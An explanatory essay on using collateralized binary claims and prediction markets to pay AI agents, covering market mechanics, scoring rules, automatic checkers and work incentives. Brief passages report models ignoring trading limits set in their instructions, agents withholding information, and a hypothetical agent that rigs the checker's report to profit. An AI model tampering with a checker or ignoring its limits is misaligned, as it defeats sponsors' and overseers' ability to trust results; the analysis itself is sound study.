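# How collateralized binary claims pay AI agents for true outcomes, and how such markets fail

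## What is a collateralized binary claim, and how does an automatic checker settle it?

A binary claim is a contract that pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and $0 if it does not. The claim is collateralized if the parties lock up the dollar when they create the contract, so the winner does not depend on anyone's promise to pay. People mostly trade such claims on prediction markets, which are exchanges where the price of a claim also serves as a forecast. The best-known prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, list claims on elections, sports and many other events.

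The traders can also be AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent that holds claims earns more when it has forecast the outcome correctly or brought it about, so claims could be used to pay agents for results that turn out to be true. The payment then depends on who or what declares the result. In some cases a program called a checker can do this, for instance by running tests on a piece of software, so nobody has to judge the agent's work by hand.

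One example of an outcome is "by Friday noon, this patch passes the test suite as it stood on Monday". A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code, and a test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. Programmers can keep improving the patch during the week, and the outcome occurs if a version submitted before Friday noon passes every test. The tests are frozen on Monday because anyone who could edit them later could make any patch pass.

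### The life of one dollar

This outcome has two opposite claims, a YES claim that pays $1 if the patch passes and a NO claim that pays $1 if it does not. A split creates one of each, a complete pair, when someone deposits $1 of collateral. According to *How Positions Work* in Polymarket's documentation, exactly $1 of locked collateral backs every such pair.

A trader with an opinion wants only one half of the pair. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) describes how Polymarket handles this by matching buyers of opposite claims. Suppose that on Monday one agent expects to repair the patch and offers 60 cents for a YES claim, while a second agent has read the code, doubts that the patch can be repaired, and offers 40 cents for a NO claim. The two offers add up to $1, so the exchange locks that dollar, splits it into a YES claim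 and a NO claim, and gives each agent the one it bid for.

On Wednesday, having fixed most of the failing tests, the first agent sells its YES claim to a third agent for 75 cents. At noon on Friday, the checker settles the claims by running the suite and reporting the result. Whoever holds the winning claim can then redeem it for the dollar.

| Agent | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bought YES at 60¢, sold it at 75¢ | +15¢ | +15¢ |
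| Bought YES at 75¢ and kept it | +25¢ | −75¢ |
| Bought NO at 40¢ and kept it | −40¢ | +60¢ |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

Both columns sum to zero because trading only moves money between the agents. The first agent did the repairs but has left by Friday. The contract pays whoever holds the claim, regardless of who did the work.

Write *Y* for what one YES claim pays and *N* for what one NO claim pays. Since exactly one of them pays,

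*Y* + *N* = 1.

Suppose the contract holds $500 for 500 complete pairs. If the patch passes, the 500 YES claims collect $1 each, and if it fails, the 500 NO claims do, so the contract owes exactly the $500 it holds. A further split adds one claim of each kind and $1 to the contract. Cancelling a complete pair before the result is known removes both claims and returns the $1. A trade only changes who owns the claims. The contract can therefore cover its payouts after any sequence of these steps. Nobody can default, because every buyer has paid its largest possible loss in advance, so an agent can trade with a stranger without checking the stranger's credit.

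Buying claims with borrowed money creates a new risk of nonpayment, this time for the lender. In *Axient*, Nechepurenko (2026) counts a claim as fully funded only if the collateral covers every possible payout and the holder owes no debt on it. Suppose an agent buys 100 YES claims at 60 cents with $20 of its own and $40 of borrowed money. The claims are fully backed by collateral, but if the patch fails they pay nothing, and the lender may lose the $40. (Nechepurenko is developing a product for such loans, which would force the borrower to sell enough claims to repay before the result becomes final.) Full collateral guarantees only payment of the claim itself, and even that assumes the locked asset keeps its value.

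### Where the design comes from

Robin Hanson worked out most of this before software existed to run it. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions. He quoted a precedent from about 1651, when physicians shut out of the medical schools challenged their rivals to a trial on several hundred patients, with 300 florins "deposited on both sides". In Hanson's scheme, a bank splits $10 into two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. In *Idea Futures*, Hanson's magazine version, the bank sells such a pair for $1 and risks nothing, since exactly one of the two will be worth $1. Bell's law review article, *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, dates the magazine version to the winter of 1991–92 and says Hanson apparently coined the term "idea futures".

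Later markets replaced the bank with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that can run programs that hold money. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, a post on the technology company's blog, traces blockchain prediction markets to proposals from 2013 and 2014. Polymarket's claims run on the system documented in Gnosis' *Developer Guide*. In that system, the claims are digital tokens, and a program holds the collateral and pays it out according to a reported result.

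### Sponsor, forecaster, worker

Since the traders' gains and losses cancel out, they can profit as a group only if somebody puts money in from outside. The sponsor does this to get either the working patch or a good estimate of whether it will work. *A market for trading software issues* (Rao, Link and colleagues, 2019) gives an example very similar to the patch. A user, Adam, wants a bug fixed within two weeks. He puts $160 into escrow and takes the UNFIXED side of a $200 contract. Beth, a developer, puts in $40 and takes the FIXED side. The contract includes verification tests that specify what counts as a fix. If Beth succeeds, she collects the $200, made up of her own $40 and Adam's $160. If she fails, Adam collects it and gains $40.

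Adam wants the fix, but he holds the claim that pays when there is none. If the fix is made, the money he loses on the claim pays for it, and if it isn't, his gain compensates him for going without. Rao and colleagues also observe that the market doesn't need the clearing organisation that guarantees trades on ordinary futures exchanges, because both deposits are already in escrow. They built a prototype and tested it in simulation.

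A sponsor may instead pay for information. In one of Hanson's invented stories, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and spends millions subsidising bets on it. A laboratory thinks an experiment costing about $300,000 would settle whether the mass exceeds a certain value. It runs the experiment in secret and finds that a high mass is very unlikely. It bets against a high mass while the market price still implies a 4% chance, then publishes the result. It begins to sell its position when the price has dropped to 0.7%, and makes $400,000.

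That laboratory is a forecaster, because its work can't change the neutrino's mass. Beth is a worker, because her effort changes the outcome she has bet on. One agent can be both. The first agent in the patch market was, since it had to estimate its own chance of success before it bid 60 cents.

### Why the price is roughly a probability

Suppose an agent believes the patch has a 70% chance of passing and the YES claim costs 60 cents. The agent expects the claim to pay 70 cents on average, for a profit of 10 cents. In general, the expected profit is *q* − *p* on a YES claim bought at price *p*, and *p* − *q* on a NO claim bought at 1 − *p*, where *q* is the agent's probability that the patch passes. Agents therefore buy YES when the price is below their probability and NO when it is above. Their purchases move the price until the two sides balance.

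Where it comes to rest depends on how much each side is willing to stake. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work this out for traders with logarithmic utility, meaning that a doubling of wealth is worth the same to them however rich they already are. Such a trader, with wealth *y*, buys

*x* = *y* (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

claims, a negative number standing for a bet on the other side. With $100, a belief of 70% and a price of 60 cents, that comes to about 42 claims, or a quarter of the trader's money. Demand is proportional to *q* − *p*, so purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, with richer traders counting for more. If wealth and belief are unrelated, the price is simply the mean belief.

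The economist Charles Manski objected that little theory supported reading prices as traders' average belief, and he gave a case in which that reading fails. In his example, traders care only about expected profit, so each bets everything it has. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three YES claims but only one and a half NO claims, so the market balances only if twice as many traders bet on NO as on YES. We could then infer from the price that a third of the traders think the event is more likely than 33%, but we would learn very little about their average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the arithmetic but consider it extreme to assume that traders care only about expected profit. With more ordinary attitudes to risk and moderately scattered beliefs, they find that the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is largest when the price is near $0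 or $1.

The mean belief can be wrong, so the better test is how often claims at a given price pay out. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades. With each contract counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.28%. A loss of 6.3% on a 5-cent claim would correspond to a true chance of about 4.7%, which is a small error for most purposes. But the estimate is fragile. Weighted by money spent, the loss on cheap claims was 19%, though too noisy to distinguish from zero, and when related contracts were counted as one event, cheap claims made a profit of 4.1%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found in 23 million sports trades on Kalshi that prices matched payout frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed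 sharply from them as expiry approached.

These are busy markets on events that most traders cannot influence. In the patch market, however, a worker who buys YES claims may then make the outcome more likely. A price of 60 cents already includes traders' guesses about whether a worker will turn up, so it is a forecast of the week's events and a poor guide to the quality of the code on Monday.

### What the checker decides

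The program that holds the collateral pays out based on a reported result and does not inspect the patch itself. In the Gnosis system, whoever sets up a contract specifies the account that will report the result, an identifier for the question, and the number of possible answers. The account later reports what share of each dollar goes to each answer, and the shares sum to one. The whole dollar can go to YES or to NO, or it might be split evenly if the contract is void, meaning it ended without a result. If the account belongs to a checker that runs the test suite at noon on Friday, the checker settles the contract without human involvement.

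What such a settlement establishes depends on the kind of checker. A formal proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a precise formal language, and checks whether the proof establishes the statement by verifying that every step follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the sponsor had in mind, and if no proof arrives, it can't determine whether the statement is true.

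A test suite decides less, because it only checks whether the code behaves as expected on a finite list of cases. A patch can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody included. But a test suite always gives an answer if each test has a time limit, and if the tests are deterministic, anyone can rerun them and get the same result. Gensyn's post calls settlement trivial for outcomes of this sort and contrasts them with questions in ordinary language, such as the 2025 Polymarket contract in which traders argued over whether the Ukrainian president's clothes counted as a suit.

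For questions like that, the checker can be a language model that reads evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) points out that this task differs from forecasting because the model has to establish whether a past event happened and whether it fits the wording of the contract. Kota gave three models up to ten retrieved documents on each of 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their verdicts with Kalshi's own. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. The vote added little because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models with correct answers changed them in response to models that were confidently wrong. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened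 on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time.

The models were small or old (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3), and current models would presumably do better. The larger difference from a test suite would remain, because a model has to judge evidence, and another model, or the same one given different documents, may judge it differently. Even at 97.9% accuracy, about one contract in fifty pays the wrong side.

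### Outcomes that settle both ways, one way, or never

The patch contract is two-sided, meaning it pays either YES or NO by Friday afternoon. Without a deadline and a finite number of tests, it might never settle either way.

If the claim "someone will prove this conjecture" has no deadline, a proof checker can confirm it when a proof turns up, but can never report that none will. "This program never crashes" is the reverse case, because one crash refutes it but no number of days without a crash confirms it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, call the first kind of claim verifiable (their example is "Bob will die") and the second falsifiable ("Bob is immortal").

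A bet on Bob's death can be an ordinary claim that pays $1 when he dies. For a bet on his immortality, they describe an asset that pays $1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. Its price also reflects a probability, because a dollar that must be returned if Bob dies is worth one minus the chance of his death. However, this asset doesn't work with full collateral, because the contract would have to keep the dollar locked to guarantee its return, and the holder could never spend it.

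A claim that never settles can still have a price, because its holder can pair it with the opposite claim and cancel both for $1. For example, the NO claim on the undated conjecture pays nothing if held forever, even if no proof exists. But if YES claims have fallen to 5 cents, the holder of a NO claim can buy one and cancel the pair, keeping 95 cents. This requires someone willing to sell a YES claim. If nobody will sell one and nobody will buy the NO claim, the NO claim is worth nothing.

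Delay by itself also lowers a claim's value. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere and the collateral earns nothing, a claim certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. Partly for this reason, Hanson had the bank pay interest on the collateral. He also noted that fifty-year-olds happily buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time. He conceded that informed traders may find the reward too small to wait for when a question takes a very long time to settle.

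The usual remedy is a deadline. "Someone will prove this conjecture by 31 December" is two-sided, but it is a different question. A NO result means only that no proof arrived in time, so the YES claim might trade at 3 cents even if nearly every mathematician believes the conjecture. A matching contract on a disproof might trade at 1 cent. The two prices need not add up to $1, because the most likely result is that neither a proof nor a disproof arrives by the deadline. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make the underlying point that when a market pays for a proof found by a theorem prover, its prices by default estimate whether the statement is provable, not whether it is true.

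Some statements can't be confirmed or refuted by any finite check. One example is "Some version of this program handles every possible input", when both versions and inputs are unlimited. Confirming it would mean trying every input, and refuting it would mean trying every version. For such statements, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that traders buy the right to play a game. A verifier names a finite set of versions, a falsifier answers with a finite set of inputs, and a computation that finishes decides who gets the dollar. The price then measures what traders would pay to play as the verifier, which can differ from the probability that the statement is true. Some such gap is unavoidable, because Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that for sufficiently complex statements, no computable rule can give every true one a value that approaches $1 and every false one a value that approaches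 $0.

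## When does a claim make it pay to report the truth?

Suppose an agent believes the patch has a probability *q* = 0.8 of passing, and a sponsor sells YES claims at a fixed price *p* of 60 cents. The agent's expected profit is *q* − *p*, or 20 cents a claim. A hundred claims cost the agent $60 and return $80 on average, so it should buy.

An agent should also buy if its belief is 0.61 or if it is certain the claim is true, so a purchase shows only that the buyer's belief is above 0.6. The size of the purchase reveals little more, because it also depends on the buyer's wealth and attitude to risk.

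For the same reason, trading profit is a poor measure of forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Foresight Arena* that it reflects not only accuracy but also how much an agent bets and its appetite for risk. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 Polymarket trades proposed by an AI agent, using the same forecasts and prices but different bet sizes. Betting $10 on each trade lost 10.7% of the money, while betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%.

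### Paying for a stated probability

A sponsor who wants an agent's probability can ask for it and pay by a scoring rule, a formula based on the stated probability *r* and the outcome. The obvious formula, which pays *r* dollars if the patch passes and 1 − *r* dollars if it fails, rewards exaggeration. An agent that believes the patch has a 0.8 chance of passing earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 cents, by reporting 0.8, but 80 cents by reporting 1.

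A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true belief earns more on average than any other answer. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a short proof. For an agent with belief *q*, the expected penalty works out to

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *r* = *q*, and the agent's answer has no effect on the second. At a belief of 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for the honest answer and 0.20 for an answer of 1. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It pays *b* ln *r* if the patch passes and *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a sum of money that sets the scale.

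Asking ten agents this way costs about ten times as much as asking one, and the sponsor ends up with ten different probabilities. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed keeping a single current probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. The payments in between cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many agents take part.

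### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Agents don't have to state probabilities to use Hanson's scheme. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show how to run it as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. Let *y* and *n* now stand for the numbers of YES and NO claims that traders hold. The program keeps track of

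*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of a YES claim is the rate at which *C* rises with *y*:

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

If a YES claim costs *p*, a NO claim costs 1 − *p*. When traders hold equal numbers of YES and NO claims, each costs 50 cents. Each purchase of YES claims raises the YES price, more slowly if *b* is large.

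Taking logarithms of the price formula gives *b* ln *p* = *y* − *C* for YES and *b* ln(1 − *p*) = *n* − *C* for NO. Suppose an agent buys YES claims until the price has risen from *p* to *r*, paying the increase in *C*. If the patch passes, the agent receives the increase in *y*, so its profit is the increase in *y* − *C*, which is *b* ln(*r*/*p*). If the patch fails, the agent receives nothing. Since *n* has not changed, its profit is the change in *n* − *C*, which is *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)), a negative number.

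An agent with belief *q* therefore expects

*b* [*q* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))].

The slope of this expression with respect to *r* is *b*(*q* − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is positive while the price *r* is below *q* and negative once it is above. The agent therefore does best by stopping at *r* = *q*, where it gets *b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the patch passes and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it fails. As at a fixed price, the agent buys as long as the next claim costs less than the agent thinks it is worth. Here each purchase raises the price, so the price at which the agent stops shows its belief.

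In this example, *b* = $100, the price is 60 cents and the agent's belief is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the agent stops below, at or above 80 cents.

| Agent stops at | YES claims bought | Patch passes | Patch fails | Average at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70¢ | 44 | +$15.4 | −$28.8 | +$6.6 |
| 80¢ | 98 | +$28.8 | −$69.3 | +$9.2 |
| 90¢ | 179 | +$40.5 | −$138.6 | +$4.7 |
| 95¢ | 254 | +$46.0 | −$207.9 | −$4.8 |

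At a fixed price of 60 cents, the same 98 claims would have earned $19.60 on average. The rising price reduces that by more than half.

The same equations give the sponsor's maximum loss. Before anyone trades, *C* is *b* ln 2. If the patch passes, the program owes *y* dollars and has collected the increase in *C*, so it has lost *y* − *C* + *b* ln 2, which equals *b* ln(2*p*) at the final price *p*. A price can't exceed $1, so the loss can't exceed *b* ln 2, and the same limit holds if the patch fails. With *b* = $100, the limit is about $69.31. If the sponsor deposits *b* ln 2 at the start, the program always has exactly *C* dollars. This is more than either *y* or *n*, so every claim is fully collateralized.

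The sponsor's largest possible loss depends on the starting price. If the market starts at 90 cents, that loss is *b* ln 10, or $230, which the sponsor suffers if traders become sure that the patch will fail and are right. Hanson still recommends that sponsors start at their own belief, because this minimises the expected cost. If the sponsor believes that the patch has a 90% chance of passing, and traders eventually find out the answer, the expected cost is $32.5 when the market starts at 90 cents and $69.3 when it starts at 50 cents.

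Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the logarithmic rule as the standard market maker for prediction markets at the time, with Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. Polymarket and Kalshi instead match buyers with sellers. Gensyn points out that such a market may have no price when nobody has posted an offer.

### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation covers an agent that trades only once. An agent that can trade again might earn more by hiding what it knows, or by misleading the others and then profiting from correcting their mistakes. Whether either strategy earns more depends on how the agents' information is related.

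Suppose two agents have each run an unreliable simulation of Friday's tests, and their errors are unrelated. Someone who already knew Friday's result would learn nothing about one simulation from the other. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), honest trading is then an equilibrium even for agents that plan ahead, meaning no agent gains by deviating while the others are honest. Now suppose the patch has two unrelated parts, each agent has inspected one of them, and the patch passes only if both parts work. The survey by Chen and Pennock reports that with independent pieces of information like these, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

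The order of trading also matters. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) lists three conditions for truthful trading, including that agents trade in a predefined order, and shows that some agent can gain by manipulation if any condition is dropped.

The proof also assumes that agents are indifferent to risk. Stopping at 80 cents risks $69.3 for an average gain of $9.2, which an agent with only $100 might well refuse. With logarithmic utility, that agent stops at about 70.5 cents, while one with $1,000 stops at about 78.5 cents. The price still moves in the right direction, but later traders can't infer the agent's belief from it unless they know its wealth and attitude to risk.

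Hanson mentions paying agents in lottery tickets as a remedy. An agent that can only win the prize or miss it cares about its chance of winning, which grows in proportion to the number of tickets it holds. This makes the agent indifferent to risk in tickets even if it is cautious with dollars. The prizes must be extreme enough to make all other differences in wealth unimportant.

Lack of money has a similar effect. An agent with $20 and no fear of losing it can push the price only from 60 to about 67 cents. With two outcomes, such an agent still moves the price towards its belief, but with three or more it may not. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proves that no smooth scoring rule always leads a trader with a limited budget to move prices towards its true belief.

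Another assumption is that the agent has no stake outside the market. If the agent is indifferent to risk, a side payment that depends only on whether the patch passes doesn't distort its forecast, because trading doesn't change that payment. But a stake in the price itself can, for instance if the sponsor will hire the agent when the price is high enough. In the example, pushing the price from 80 to 85 cents lowers the agent's expected profit by only 90 cents, so a small outside benefit is enough to distort the forecast.

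The proof assumes that the agent can't change *q*. Chen and Pennock give the example of a software developer who bets on a delivery date and then works faster or slower to win. The logarithmic rule can even pay an agent more for making a patch fail than for making it pass. At a price of 60 cents and *b* = $100, an agent that can guarantee that the patch passes earns at most $51.1, while one that can guarantee that it fails earns up to $91.6, because failure is the more surprising result. The survey describes scoring rules that never reward an agent for harming the sponsor, but their worst-case cost grows with the number of agents.

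Finally, a claim pays based on the checker's report, so agents forecast the report. If the checker passes every working patch but also one failing patch in ten, an agent that thinks a patch has an 80% chance of working should push the price to 82 cents.

A market can be designed to settle on the evidence traders submit rather than directly on an event. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes such markets for questions like which of two language models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions, and the market settles according to how the models do on them. A trader's belief about the settlement therefore depends on which questions it chooses to submit. Hossain and colleagues limit how much a trader can gain by submitting selectively, and prove that full and honest reporting earns within a small margin of the best possible strategy.

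### How profit reaches an AI agent

So far we have assumed that the agent tries to make money. People want money because they can spend it, but a language model has no obvious use for a profit of $28.80. Its operator has to connect the profit to something that affects the agent's behaviour, and how the operator does this determines which of the conditions hold.

One option is to use the profit, or a score, as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the higher-reward attempts more likely. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model this way on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions. The model searched the web for evidence from before a cutoff date and stated a probability. Its reward was 1 minus its Brier score, or 0.55 if it gave no answer. An honest forecast gets at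 least 0.75 on average, even from a model that knows nothing and answers 50%, so answering honestly always had a higher expected reward than not answering.

Before training, the model failed to answer 21% of the test questions; afterwards, it answered nearly all of them. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, but answering 50% every time would have beaten both with 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. A proper reward makes honest reporting the best strategy given what the model knows, but it doesn't add to what the model knows.

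Such a reward is also noisy. A forecast of 70% may be right even if the event does not happen, but training then penalises it. The reward favours honest probabilities only over many questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened. Market prices could serve as more frequent targets, but the model would then also learn the market's errors.

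An agent rewarded for trading profit instead of a score would have little reason to learn whether a probability was 65% or 95%. To profit from a single claim at a fixed price, it only has to be on the right side of the price often enough. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained two models on outcomes and then calculated what the models would have earned by buying one claim per question on Polymarket. They would have made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, although neither had a better Brier score than the market.

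An operator can also leave the agents as they are and select the profitable ones. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes systems in which many small programs, none of which tries to maximise anything, bid for the right to act next. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. No program can bid more than it owns, so programs that overestimate the value of their actions lose the ability to act.

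This kind of selection changes how much risk an agent should take. Suppose a thousand agents each bet on ten unrelated contracts, one after another. Each YES claim costs 60 cents and has an 80% chance of being true. Betting everything each time maximises expected profit, but only about 107 agents would have any money left at the end. An agent that stakes half its money each time, as logarithmic utility recommends here, would have about two and a half times its original money after a typical run of eight wins and two losses. If the operator keeps every agent that still has money, the cautious ones survive. If it keeps only the richest, it selects agents that bet everything, because the 107 that still had money would each have 165 times what they started with.

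Luck also slows selection. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 settled predictions to reliably detect an agent whose average Brier score beats the market's by 0.02, and four times as many to detect an advantage half that size.

An agent's profit could also pay for its computing time. Winning would then let it run more searches or tests on its next contract, and it would stop working once it had spent everything. Money would be useful to such an agent, but an extra dollar would not always be worth the same. If a full test run costs $50, an agent with $45 has good reason to take a risky bet for the last $5, while an agent with $51 has good reason to avoid one.

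In the most familiar arrangement, the agent's operator receives the money. Robinhood, a large American trading platform for private investors, announced in May 2026 that customers can connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. The customer keeps the profit, and the market's incentives affect the agent only through the customer's choice of model, instructions and software.

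Instructions alone may not keep an AI agent within its trading limits. Wang and colleagues built an agent that trades real money on Polymarket. A language model supplies the probabilities, and ordinary code limits the stakes. They kept the limits out of the model's instructions partly because models in an earlier trading experiment had often ignored limits that appeared only there.

### Pay and aims

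An agent's pay is aligned with the truth if a truthful report earns it the most. The mathematics of scoring rules concerns only this kind of alignment. It shows that an agent that maximises its expected payment will state its belief, provided that the conditions hold. It doesn't establish what any particular agent is trying to do, so it can't show that an agent's aims are aligned with the truth, meaning that the agent tries to report truthfully whether or not this pays.

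This is partly an advantage for a sponsor, who can buy forecasts from strangers' agents without knowing what the agents want, as long as they respond to the payment. But AI agents may not respond as the theory predicts. In the experiment by Galanis, agents traded under the logarithmic rule and could also post public comments. In 99% of the markets, their comments were on average shorter than their private notes and held back information. Agents did not become more open at their last trade, when they had nothing left to gain from secrecy, so the payoffs alone can't explain their secrecy.

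Training a model on a proper score may bring its aims closer to what it is paid for, because the reward changes the model itself. But the training doesn't determine which aim the model acquires. A model could score well because it tries to be accurate, because it tries to get a high score, or because it learned habits that happened to work on the training questions. As long as accuracy is the only way to get a high score, the developer sees much the same forecasts in all three cases.

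An agent that wants accurate prices and one that wants money may act differently when a condition fails. Suppose one agent of each kind believes that the patch has an 80% chance of passing. In identical markets, both push the price from 60 to 80 cents and hold the same claims. Their trading records are the same until Thursday, when both discover that they can alter the checker's report. The first agent tells the sponsor. The second buys more YES claims, pushing the price to 99 cents, and makes sure the report shows that the patch passed, which earns it another $21.3.

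## When does a claim make it pay to do the work?

An agent that holds YES claims also has an honest way to make them pay, which is to repair the patch. Suppose the patch passes with probability *s*₀ if the agent does nothing and *s* if it does the work, and the work costs *c*. If the agent holds *N* claims, the work raises its expected payout by

*N*(*s* − *s*₀),

so an agent that is indifferent to risk does the work if this exceeds *c*. Take 100 claims, a chance that rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and $30 of computing time. The work adds $70 and costs $30, so it pays.

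What the agent gave for its claims makes no difference at this point, because that money is already spent. The price matters earlier, when the agent decides whether to buy. An agent that buys at price *p* and then works expects a profit of *N*(*s* − *p*) − *c*, so it enters only if

*N*(*s* − *p*) ≥ *c*.

In the example, this holds at any price up to 60 cents. At 80 cents, the agent would need 300 claims to cover the same $30.

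The sponsor needs both conditions to hold. Suppose the work costs $75 and the claims sell for 10 cents. An agent that buys 100 claims and does the work earns $5 on average, so entering is profitable. But it earns $10 on average if it buys the claims and does nothing, because they pay out a fifth of the time anyway. The sponsor can prevent this by selling at *s*₀ or above. At exactly *s*₀ the two conditions are the same, and the agent makes money only by improving the patch's chances.

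### A bounty with a deposit

Suppose the sponsor splits $100 into complete pairs, sells the agent the 100 YES claims at 60 cents each and keeps the NO claims. If the patch passes, the agent gets its $60 back plus $40. If the patch fails, the sponsor keeps the $60. The agent has in effect put down a $60 deposit to compete for a $40 bounty. For *N* claims sold at a price of *p* dollars each, the deposit is *Np* and the bounty is *N*(1 − *p*). Adam and Beth's contract had the same form, with a $40 deposit and a $160 bounty.

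An ordinary bounty requires no deposit and pays whoever delivers the work. Alternatively, the sponsor can choose one worker and put the payment in escrow until the patch passes. The table compares the three arrangements, with the payments set so that a worker with a 90% chance of success just breaks even. It excludes the patch's value to the sponsor.

| Arrangement | Sponsor locks up | Worker locks up | Worker's result, pass / fail | Sponsor's result, pass / fail |
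|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty of $33.33 | nothing | nothing | +$3.33 / −$30 | −$33.33 / 0 |
| $33.33 in escrow | $33.33 | nothing | +$3.33 / −$30 | −$33.33 / 0 |
| 100 YES claims at 60¢ | $40 | $60 | +$10 / −$90 | −$40 / +$60 |

Each arrangement costs the sponsor $30 on average, which is the cost of the work, but they differ in who bears the risk. A worker that fails to earn a bounty loses $30 of effort, while one that bought claims also loses $60 in cash, which compensates the sponsor.

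Hanson (1993) points out in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* that even ordinary prizes require researchers to risk their own time and capital. He therefore expected most researchers to join private laboratories and give up most of their rights to the winnings in return for a steadier income. Claims require more capital than prizes do, so a capable agent without money needs a backer.

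The deposit keeps out careless attempts. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds one time in ten is worth making for a $33.33 bounty, but an agent that first had to buy 100 claims at 60 cents each would lose more than $30 on average.

A claim with a deadline also returns the sponsor's money if nobody succeeds. Hanson notes that the patron of an unclaimed prize loses little beyond the effort of defining and advertising it, and the use of some tied-up assets. Without a deadline, though, those assets can stay tied up for good. In *blockchain theorem bounties*, Fomin (2024) presented a website where people offer play money for proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. One user, Bolton Bailey, offered a bounty for a proof that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. His formal statement did not exclude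 the zero polynomial, so it was false and nobody could ever collect. Bailey noticed within moments, but he pointed out that he would have had no way to recover real money. Another user suggested offering a bounty for a disproof of every statement as well. With a binary claim, the sponsor could wait for the deadline and collect on its NO claims.

Claims also give the sponsor a price to watch while it waits, whereas an unclaimed bounty shows only that nobody has collected it yet. But the price is hard to interpret. An agent that will pay at most 60 cents each for 100 claims may have a 90% chance of success and $30 of costs, or a 60% chance and no costs. Once other traders know that the first kind of agent has bought its claims and started work, they should value a claim at 90 cents.

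### Sharing the reward with people who do nothing

That last fact creates a problem, because anyone who expects the work to happen can buy claims and profit. Alexander (2022), in *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets*, describes housemates who bet on whether someone would clean up their backyard. They hoped somebody would buy a lot of YES, do the job and take their money. Alexander calls this "strictly worse than a regular bounty system", partly because anyone who suspects a housemate will do the job can take a share of the winnings, and those who bet NO have a reason to sabotage the cleanup.

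In the patch market, suppose an idle trader has already bought 40 of the 100 claims. The worker can buy only the other 60. If it buys them at 60 cents each and does the work, it gains $18 on the claims, which doesn't cover the $30 cost of the work. It would have to pay 40 cents or less per claim. But if the other holders know the worker's plan, they have no reason to sell at that price. Their claims will be worth 90 cents if the worker goes ahead, so each holder would rather keep its own and let the others sell. If they all hold out, the worker doesn't do the work and the claims are worth 20 cents.

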